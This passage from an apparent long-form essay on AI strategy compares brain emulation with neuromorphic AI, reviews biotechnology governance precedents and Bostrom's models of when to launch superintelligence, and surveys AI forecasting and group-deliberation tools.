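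Larger models are further from emulation. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses that ran on a Japanese supercomputer. It covers only the cortex, and its makers built it from databases of cell types and connections instead of copying one mouse's brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and mentions doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Even if the model predicted brain activity well, it would be a simulation rather than an emulation unless its internal causes also matched the brain's.

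### Testing emulation for coupling

The main worry is that knowledge gained from work on brain emulation would also help people build neuromorphic AI. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that attempts at emulation "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a crude emulation. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, explains that the two are hard to separate because both need powerful computers and neuroscience, although emulation depends more on detailed measurements and neuromorphic AI more on understanding the principles of how the brain works. He hoped that tiny probes inside living brains would favour emulation, but by his own account they would also reveal how neural circuits work.

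Some supporters of emulation want its discoveries to spread. The Asimov Press essay presents brain models as a way to study nature's computational solutions and use them elsewhere. Researchers have begun doing this on a small scale. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses fly wiring to control a body, and *FlyCNS* (2026) bases a control system for moving bodies on the same wiring. Neither task is close to the abilities that would make AI dangerous.

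Experts have disagreed about how much emulation could contribute to AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. None of the respondents from the 100 most cited AI authors chose emulation, but 46 per cent of those at conferences on general AI did. Progress since then has favoured the view of the most cited authors.

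Most of the components that AI and brain emulation share come from AI. Brain researchers use AI to trace neurons and compress images, and they run their models on the same kind of chips as AI companies. Simulating a mouse brain with simple neuron models would take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, several times what a leading chip holds. Emulation, like AI, would therefore benefit from more memory and faster links between chips, but it has too few researchers to have much influence on chip makers.

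Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Grants are also modest. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project to spread the imaging methods behind the fly map to other parts of biology. Emulation and AI share some employers, such as Google Research, whose *A connectomics milestone* describes mapping the male fly brain. So few people could hardly speed up AI by moving into it, though one of them could bring an important idea.

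At present, AI also drives demand for emulation more than the reverse. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes Eon Systems' aim of emulating brains so that humans can flourish alongside superintelligence. Successful emulation could reverse this. Eth describes the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that companies would copy the most profitable emulated workers until the copies did almost all the work. Some of them would presumably do AI research.

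*c* currently looks small for emulation. It could grow if researchers mapped mammal brains and found out how those brains learn from so few examples.

### Whether emulation would be safer

*Superintelligence 27* sets out three claimed advantages of emulation over other machine intelligence, along with Bostrom's doubts about them. One is that people understand human minds better than artificial ones. Bostrom replied that people would understand a modified emulation much less well, and that designers could make other AI easier to understand.

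Supporters also expect emulations to inherit human values. However, an emulation might be accurate enough to do a job but not to preserve the original person's values, and humans are often unkind themselves.

The last claimed advantage is a slower take-off, meaning a slower rise from human-level to far superhuman ability. Emulations might run inefficiently, or they might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. Bostrom was not sure that either would slow the take-off. A slow take-off would give people more time to respond, but it would also make competition between several powers more likely, which he thought bad. *Superintelligence 27* adds that emulation may bring more abrupt progress. For example, a nearly complete emulation might be useless until researchers supplied the last detail.

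Eth is more optimistic. He argues that small errors in an emulation might do little harm, because brains withstand small disturbances, and that psychologists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. He adds that the world already contains billions of human-level minds and none has taken over. That is reassuring about a few emulations running at human speed, but he also cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might think 1,000 times faster.

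### The second transition

Emulation would not remove the danger from AI. Other AI need not copy the structure of a human brain, so it could eventually become more powerful than emulations and bring about a *second transition*. Bostrom thought this transition would probably be less explosive, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast. Emulations more intelligent than biological people might also handle it better, and the group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without interference from rivals. He concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect is unclear once the second is included.

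Eth thinks emulation should come first if people can advance it without making neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive before it. He argues that if a team of fast, able emulations could not build AI safely, biological humans would be even less likely to do so. He hopes the public would insist on emulating ethical people, but concedes that in the economy Hanson describes, the market would select for profit, and competition might lead companies to neglect safety.

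Suppose, using invented figures, that building AI directly carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, that the arrival of emulation carries 5 per cent, and that building AI later with the emulations' help carries 10 per cent. Going through both transitions would carry a risk of 14.5 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), which is lower than the 20 per cent from building AI directly. But a programme to develop emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead. If that carried a 30 per cent risk, the programme would increase the overall risk if the chance of producing neuromorphic AI was above about 35 per cent. The result is also sensitive to the other figures. If the second transition carried a risk of 16 per cent instead of 10, emulation would bring no benefit even without neuromorphic AI. *Superintelligence 27* warns that detailed arguments of this kind may be brittle.

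### What today's AI has changed

Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger if one doubted that humans could solve the control problem and worried less about neuromorphic AI, the second transition and a world of competing powers. It was also stronger if emulation and AI were likely to arrive at about the same time, and if one wanted superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

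AI has affected the timing condition more than the others. If the two technologies were close, a modest effort could decide which came first. But if emulation of a human brain is 25 years away, advanced AI will almost certainly arrive first on the short forecast, and emulation has a reasonable chance of arriving first only on the long one. Since cheaper brain mapping depends on better AI, progress in AI would also tend to bring both dates forward.

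Developers built today's leading AI without brain scans, so neuromorphic AI now seems less likely to come first. However, emulation is likely to arrive in time only if current methods stall, and AI developers would then be looking hard for new ideas, including from neuroscience. The risk of spillover is therefore greatest when emulation could still help.

Bostrom had doubts about emulation partly because he thought designers could make AI easier to understand than an emulation. That doubt is now weaker, because companies train their models instead of writing the rules by hand, and can explain only part of what happens inside them. Competition between companies and between governments has already begun, so emulation would also do less to create it. It is still unclear whether people can solve the control problem. The Asimov Press essayist began studying emulation mainly to reduce the dangers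 of AI, but is now less certain that it would help, because AI is developing so fast.

### Computer hardware

Better computer chips are a shared component because AI runs on them. Eth notes that better chips also let researchers test algorithms faster, and that better AI can help design chips.

Bostrom thought faster hardware progress would be harmful on balance. It would bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had made. Plentiful spare computing power could also make the take-off faster, leaving less time to respond and less chance to limit how much hardware an AI could access. Small projects, which he expected to be less careful, would be more likely to win. However, a fast take-off might also let a single power take charge and avoid a struggle between rivals. His judgement gives weight to everyone who might live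 in the future. Someone who cares only about people alive now might prefer faster progress, because new technology could save those people's lives.

*Superintelligence 27* also reports two objections from Kenzi Amodei. The first concerns the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have found no sign of other civilisations, so something must usually prevent civilisations from arising or from spreading visibly through space. An AI that took over and colonised space would be just as visible, so AI is probably not the obstacle. If the obstacle lies ahead of humanity, dangers that come before AI may be greater than Bostrom thought, and there is less reason to delay AI. This is a weak basis for speeding up chip development, because the obstacle may be in the past, such as the origin of life, and because, as a commenter replied, AI could destroy a civilisation without ever leaving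 its planet.

Amodei's other objection was to Bostrom's view that existing hardware was already good enough for many tools that help people communicate and deliberate. She answered that people in the 1800s could have thought they had enough machines, and would have been wrong. She is right that nobody can foresee every use of better hardware, but her objection holds only if the unforeseen uses are valuable enough to outweigh a direct and predictable boost to AI.

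### AI-based coordination tools

Whether improving a tool for negotiation or group decisions also speeds up AI depends on which part of the tool a developer improves. Bostrom's remark about hardware suggests that funders can improve these tools without paying for better chips, but many of the tools now run on general AI models. Connecting an existing model to a library of treaties, or designing a better way for delegates to compare proposals, produces little that would help anyone train a stronger AI. But a team that trains a model to plan further ahead or predict how people will react improves general abilities that would also be useful for AI research and manipulation.

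Money and demand are harder to control. A ministry that pays to use a model helps finance its successor, and officials who come to depend on the tool may be reluctant to restrict the company that supplies it. Nobody has measured these effects for coordination tools. A funder can reduce them by paying for interfaces, testing and staff training, choosing tools that work with several suppliers' models, and withholding any new training data from AI developers.

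## Tracing how biotechnology changes institutions and the motive to hurry

Biotechnology could change how people govern AI even if it never made anyone more intelligent. Biologists and governments have tried several times to restrain dangerous techniques, and people who write rules for AI borrow from those attempts. Cheaper biological weapons would make the years before advanced AI more dangerous. Better medicine could make people more patient, because those who expect to live longer have less reason to rush to build an AI that might save their lives.

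### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with this "recombinant" DNA, and laboratories seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger, but not to do the riskiest experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976.

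The agreement largely held, though in 1977 a team in San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as experience suggested that most experiments were safer than people had feared. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. Bostrom (2026) similarly warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that pausing AI too early could make people less willing to pause when it would help.

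Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research in 1974, most of them depended on public grants, and hardly any company had money at stake. The leading AI developers are companies that pay for their own research and could lose much of their value if they stopped. Biologists could also use weakened bacteria to test whether the dangers they feared were real, whereas some dangers of AI may appear only in systems more capable than any developers can test today.

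AI researchers have nevertheless used Asilomar as a model. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, held a conference there and published 23 principles for AI, including one that asked developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Its open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and cited human cloning and inherited gene editing as technologies society had paused. The leading companies did not stop, and no funding agency had the NIH's power to make them.

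### The gene-edited births of 2018

In December 2015, a summit organised by the American, British and Chinese scientific academies said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited children until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed that doing so was acceptable. He Jiankui created gene-edited children anyway. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and none of them stopped him or made the plans public.

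In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists that included Berg asked governments to adopt a worldwide moratorium. Governments never agreed on one, although many already had national bans. A third summit, in 2023, repeated that the practice was unacceptable for the time being. By then nobody had confirmed any births beyond the three from He's experiment.

The scientists' agreement thus restrained nearly everyone except the one person determined to ignore it. That may be tolerable when a breach endangers three children, but not if one breach could endanger everybody. The restraint was also easy to accept, since few parents wanted the procedure and no industry depended on it. The difficulty of detection is a closer parallel to AI. He kept the pregnancies secret for months, and AI companies can likewise use a powerful model internally before they tell anyone about it.

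### DNA synthesis screening

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which could unknowingly supply someone who wanted to make a dangerous pathogen. In 2009 several of the largest suppliers formed a consortium whose members screen both customers and the sequences they order. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it published a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

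Voluntary screening has lasted for more than 15 years, but it has never covered every supplier. Companies that screen bear a cost that competitors can avoid, and a customer they refuse can try another supplier. AI companies face the same problem when they pay for safety tests that their rivals skip.

Governments could similarly regulate a few suppliers instead of a great many users by requiring companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power to check their customers. The orders themselves would be harder to judge than orders for DNA. A DNA supplier can compare a sequence with a list of known threats, but a cloud company can't tell from a computing job whether the resulting model will be dangerous. The largest AI developers also own many of their data centres, so there may be no independent supplier to check them.

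### The warning against mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one form of each. A "mirror" bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such an organism, warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise it. They thought it was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try to make one unless new evidence showed it would be safe, and funders not to pay for attempts.

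Scientists continued the discussion in Paris and Manchester in 2025. They disagreed about where research should stop, because individual mirror-image molecules are harmless and may make longer-lasting drugs. The warning has not yet been tested, since nobody was close to making the organism. Still, this is one of the few cases in which researchers gave up a line of work before anyone had built a career or a company on the finished product. It is also a clear example of what Sandbrink and colleagues describe as halting a technology that increases risk.

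It is too late to act on general AI systems before there is money at stake, but this may still be possible for particular uses that nobody sells yet. The table compares the four cases with AI.

| Case | Who has to hold back | Commercial value | Ease of detecting a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | A small number of laboratories, mostly with public grants | Low at first | Moderate, through colleagues and funders |
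| Gene-edited births | Any fertility clinic with the right specialists | Low, and illegal in many countries | Hard before the birth |
| DNA synthesis | Dozens of suppliers | Moderate, with a cost for screening | Moderate, through audits |
| Mirror life | A few research groups | Low for whole organisms | Fairly easy while it needs large, expert teams |
| Advanced AI | A few leading companies, with others close behind | Very high | Easier for large data centres than for new methods |

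The cases suggest that scientists can restrain themselves when there are few of them, they lose little by it, and they depend on a common funder. AI meets only the first condition, and only partly. A foundation that wants better precedents can pay for screening or the mirror-life meetings without hurrying any new biotechnology.

### More dangerous years before AI

Biological weapons are a state risk, and cheaper methods raise the yearly chance of an attack because more people could carry one out. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates this with 3,000 molecular biologists who act independently and could each end civilisation. Adding one more would shorten civilisation's median lifespan by 28 days. These figures imply that each biologist has about a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, and that the median lifespan is 231 years. With 30,000 such people,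 it would be 23 years.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* adds that the first superintelligence might be no more dangerous than one extra biologist. This assumes that the AI is no more likely than a biologist to cause a catastrophe, a large assumption when the AI could be far more capable. The model is more convincing about biology, although real people differ greatly in skill and very few want to kill on a catastrophic scale.

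This danger strengthens the case for building AI sooner, because superintelligence might reduce threats such as synthetic biology (McAleese, 2022, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*). The danger could also lead governments to create powers that they might later use to control AI.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An example would be a simple way for one person to kill millions. People can't uninvent a technology, and *Nick Bostrom an introduction draft* stresses that they innovate largely by trial and error.

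The hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually produce a technology that makes devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no global authority can solve the worst problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will probably want to cause harm. Since it would be very hard to stop all dangerous research or change everyone's motives, he considers two main remedies. Extremely effective policing could stop individuals, for example by having everyone wear a device that sends encrypted video and sound to monitoring stations. Stronger global governance could stop states from developing the technology or refusing to control it.

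Both remedies could make limits on AI easier to enforce, but critics think the danger of abuse outweighs the protection. A government able to find one biologist with a secret plan could also find every journalist's source and every member of an opposition party. Officials might keep these powers after the danger had passed. Opponents of a single world authority would have no foreign country to shelter them. If that authority also controlled the first advanced AI, it might become impossible to remove from power. Bostrom acknowledged the danger of tyranny in 2019 and didn't claim that the hypothesis was certainly true. His 2026 paper includes a move towards totalitarian control among the ways that enforcing an AI pause could go wrong.

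Surveillance would also flag innocent people. Suppose officials monitor a million people, ten of whom are dangerous, using software that flags 99 per cent of dangerous people and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with the ten dangerous ones. A government can reduce the risk while restricting freedom less by stockpiling protective equipment, cleaning indoor air and preparing vaccines. If these measures worked well enough, they would weaken the argument for more intrusive powers.

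### What a biological crisis would do to AI governance

The COVID-19 pandemic gives some evidence about whether a biological crisis would leave governments better or worse able to deal with AI. In 2023 the British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce, which it said it had modelled on the taskforce that obtained COVID-19 vaccines. The AI taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models. Officials had learned that a small team with money, outside experts and direct access to ministers could act quickly, and they applied that lesson to AI within three years.

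The pandemic also used up political goodwill. By September 2021, legislatures in at least 26 American states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials. Members of the World Health Organization spent more than three years negotiating a pandemic agreement, and when they adopted it in May 2025, they postponed one of the hardest questions, how countries would share pathogens and the benefits of research on them.

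A future crisis could have either effect, depending partly on its timing and cause. A crisis ten years before advanced AI might leave behind trained inspectors and new international habits, while one a year before would mainly take up the time of the ministers and experts most needed for AI policy. An attack by someone who had used AI to prepare it would put AI regulation at the top of the agenda, but a natural outbreak might make AI look like the quickest way to find a cure.

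### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The hope of cures is also the main reason to hurry in Bostrom's 2026 paper. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

In his simplest calculation, the only options are to launch immediately or never. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of another 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

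In the next model people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly rate of death before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at *p* and falls by a fixed proportion each year. If that proportion is *g*, the corresponding continuous rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years,

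or immediately if this is not positive.

If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. Each person also has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, but those who die lose a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which is 80 per cent likely. The expected loss is therefore also about 2 percentage points, and the best delay in the model is only eight months. The best delay is 9.4 years if the initial risk is 50 per cent, and zero if it is 5 per cent.

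Bostrom found that the best delay was usually short, because people need not wait long if safety improves very quickly and gain little by waiting if it hardly improves. But some results depend heavily on how people value the future. With a 50 per cent risk and no safety progress, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people discount future years by 3 per cent a year, the best choice is never to launch. If they still discount the future but life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

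A more detailed version separates the time before AI is ready from a later pause before its full use. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it and use it to help them. He assumes that the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for the following year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it fully.

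### How longer lives would change the best delay

Ordinary medicine could reduce what people lose by waiting, because it could lower *m*₀. The table applies the formula to longer lives, assuming that the risk from AI falls by 10 per cent a year and that success still gives people 1,400 years of life. The last column gives the risk that remains at launch in cases where waiting is better under the model.

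| Average years left without AI | Best delay, 5% initial risk | Best delay, 20% initial risk | Best delay, 50% initial risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 43 | None | 15 months | 9.9 years | 18% |
| 60 | None | 4.0 years | 12.7 years | 13% |
| 80 | None | 6.6 years | 15.3 years | 10% |

Demographers have estimated that eliminating cancer would add roughly three years to life expectancy in a rich country, which would lengthen the best delay by only about seven months. Twenty extra years would make a large difference, but would probably require treatments that slow ageing itself. At an initial risk of 5 per cent, any delay would be best in the model only if people had at least about 160 years left to live.

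Bostrom's detailed version gives similar results. If AI is ready now with an initial risk of 80 per cent, the best pause in one of his scenarios is 6.3 years. It rises to 18 years if the death rate immediately falls to the level he expects after a successful launch, and shrinks to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles, as it might if biological weapons spread. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, the pause stays at 1.3 years even with the lower death rate, partly because safety research soon slows down and partly because he discounts future years by 3 per cent.

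Bostrom doubts that weaker AI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. He gives no probability for a breakthrough in ageing, but he points out that people could become more patient as soon as they expected one. If they were confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Longevity research could therefore influence AI policy before anyone received a treatment, whereas reprogenetics has no such effect until the children grow up.

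This requires the people who control AI development to share the motive in the model. A company that fears its rivals will not slow down just because its customers expect to live longer. AI-designed treatments might even increase the demand for stronger AI. Among the public, Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to favour an earlier launch, so longevity treatments that reached only the rich would leave many of the most impatient people as impatient as before.

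### Replies to the paper

Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected most to its leaving out future generations. In the comments on the online version, Oliver Habryka argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out if they had. Jan Kulveit observed that even people now alive want things the model omits, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Other commenters answered that most people behave as if they care much more about living relatives than about distant descendants. That seems true, but someone can put their family first and still regard human extinction as far worse than their own death.

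Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that it could be part of a more complex position. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, considers this too convenient, because Bostrom published the argument for speed and left the analysis that includes future people for later. He also criticises Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent, and thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk.

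Another commenter noted that the model has no outcome worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled the AI, everyone else might live very long lives in servitude, which would make a successful launch worth less than 1,400 healthy years.

Kulveit predicted that people would informally quote the paper as support for speed, and some soon did. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos praised the paper as an endorsement of his cause. In *Import AI 445*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) mentioned the possible pause but headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". According to the paper, its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

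Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), like Bostrom's model, identifies a motive to hurry. It weighs the risk of launching AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. It finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Longer lives would reduce the extra risk that selfish people should accept, but would not reduce the dangers to humanity as a whole.

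One commenter suggested cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, as a safer way to pursue the same benefit. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics, or preferably in longevity medicine, would lengthen the delay that is best for people now alive, although hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He added that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still kill them while they waited. He thought the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace only if people became safe both individually and collectively.

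## Testing tools for forecasting and group decisions

Researchers can already test software for forecasting and group decisions because the tests don't require clinical trials or a new generation of children. They have mostly measured forecast accuracy, agreement within discussion groups and prices in simulated sales, rather than whether the software improves government. All of these measures could improve without changing any decisions about AI.

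### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are general language models inside a program, called a scaffold, that takes them through a research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one from the start-up FutureSearch. The user asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes the program had started three subagents, which are copies of the model working on separate parts of the question, and had read 16 websites. After five minutes it estimated the chance for the United States at 7 per cent. The reasons in its output were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness, and that nobody measures colds well enough to confirm such a fall.

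The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines a longer sequence used by the start-up Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards irrelevant or outdated material. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final figure.

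Many developers also adjust the result. Suppose events to which a program gives an 80 per cent chance happen 89 per cent of the time. The developer can fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, to past questions and convert each raw probability *p* into a corrected one, *p*′:

ln[*p*′/(1 − *p*′)] = *a* + *b* × ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

With *a* at 0 and *b* at 1.5, 80 per cent becomes 89 per cent and 50 per cent stays the same. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a collection of 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that this correction improved the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not), so lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

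The choice of model matters most, but a good scaffold helps. In a tournament in autumn 2025, the five best programs with scaffolds beat a plain version by 5 to 11 points per question, about as much as the underlying models improve in nine months. Winners called a model about 28 times per question, compared with seven times for the others. Some of the worst errors were basic. One program lost 80 points on one question because it confused units, and others assumed an open question was already settled and gave a near-certain answer.

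### Comparing AI with the best human forecasters

Early claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters mostly relied on questions about past events. The answers may have been in a model's training data or in a search result with the wrong date, and a model can't reliably make forecasts as if it hadn't seen them. One team reported that AI forecasts were more accurate than a human crowd's on 177 past questions, but the result did not replicate on a different set.

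FutureEval avoids this problem. Metaculus (2026) set it up to compare AI programs with selected human experts, called Pros, on questions that nobody can answer yet. On a yes-or-no question, the programs score 100 × ln(*b*/*q*), where *b* is the probability they gave the true outcome and *q* is the probability the Pros gave it. A score of −20 means the programs gave the true outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the Pros did. The table shows the average score of a team of the best programs in each season.

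| Season | Score against the Pros | Pros significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which compared ten Pros with the ten best programs and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.935). The *p*-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6.5 points in the Pros' favour to 6 in the programs'. Even so, a gap as large as the one in 2025 looks very unlikely.

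The result applies to a team of the best programs. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08, and four of the ten Pros beat every individual program. A ministry that bought one forecasting product without checking its record could do much worse than the Pros.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test, has produced similar results, but its comparison with humans is weaker. In July 2026 the institute could not statistically distinguish superforecasters from Cassi's system (*p* = 0.41) or from entries by xAI and Google DeepMind (*p* between 0.14 and 0.16). Cassi's system also ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets, which no AI had done before. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

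Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the point is fair. The firm also notes that the AI sees the current market price on market questions, and that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated with those prices at 0.994. In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) examined results for 527 forecasters on ForecastBench. After he corrected for the number of tests, none of them, including the superforecaster median, had clearly beaten the market price they were shown. Matching a good market price is useful, but a minister deciding on a new AI law will usually have no such price to start from.

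Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI programs took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition that ended in September 2026. The winning developer had spent under 150 hours and about $2,000. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months.

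Lower prices may change how people use forecasts more than further gains in accuracy would. A team of superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An official could afford to ask about every option in a draft policy instead of one or two.

### People forecasting with AI help

*AI-Augmented Predictions*, by Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, reports the main randomised experiment on people who forecast with an AI assistant. The researchers gave 991 people six questions and an assistant. The control group used an older model that offered no numerical predictions. Two treatment groups used GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed in one group to reason like a superforecaster and in the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before).

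Both treatment groups were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the gain was 41 per cent with the good assistant and 29 per cent with the flawed one, but they had not planned that analysis in advance. Deliberately bad advice therefore reduced the gain surprisingly little, perhaps because either assistant gave people relevant facts and made them think for longer. The experiment used an old model and ordinary volunteers, so its results are a poor guide to how much an experienced official would gain from a current model.

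AI has improved since then. If a program already forecasts as well as an expert, a person who edits its answer could make it worse. A forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the issue is now how much human supervision these programs still need. He has seen Preseen's program interpret Ethiopian election results in Amharic, but also misapply probability and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

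### Why an accurate forecast may not improve policy

A forecast improves a decision only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose preparing for an AI-assisted cyberattack costs £2 million and would prevent £20 million of damage if the attack happened. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent. A program that corrected the estimate from 30 to 40 per cent would get a better accuracy score but leave the decision unchanged, while a correction from 8 to 12 per cent would reverse the decision.

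Even an accurate answer to the conditional questions that ministers ask may not show what a policy would cause. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because voters tend to turn against the governing party when the economy is already bad. A forecast about AI regulation could mislead in the same way, because countries might pass strict laws after serious accidents. Strict laws would then predict further accidents even if they prevented some. An AI program could try to separate causation from correlation by making forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, which would be far too much work for people. At least one company tries this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the idea in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload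 a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

AI forecasters have also underestimated progress in AI, as the institute's human panel did. In summer 2026, for example, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, that year. Asking a program to assume that AI will advance quickly may not help. According to researchers at the institute, the program then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the assumption implies. Poor forecasts of AI progress are a serious weakness in a tool for AI policy, and an average score across elections, oil prices and epidemics would not reveal it.

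Finally, forecasting tools help only if people use them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest buyers because they can profit immediately. The start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, though this does not show that ministers acted on the results. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) points out that a tool can fail to spread even when it would benefit an organisation, because someone has to risk their reputation by introducing it. Public comparisons of forecasts could lower that risk. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the predictions of three AI companies beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, so anyone can check later who was right.

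### The Habermas Machine

Other tools help people decide together when they disagree about what should happen. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built one that drafts statements a divided group can support (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named the tool after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that political decisions gain legitimacy from open discussion.

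Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many possible group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule and shows the group the top drafts. The members rank these and write criticisms of the winner. The first model then uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members choose again.

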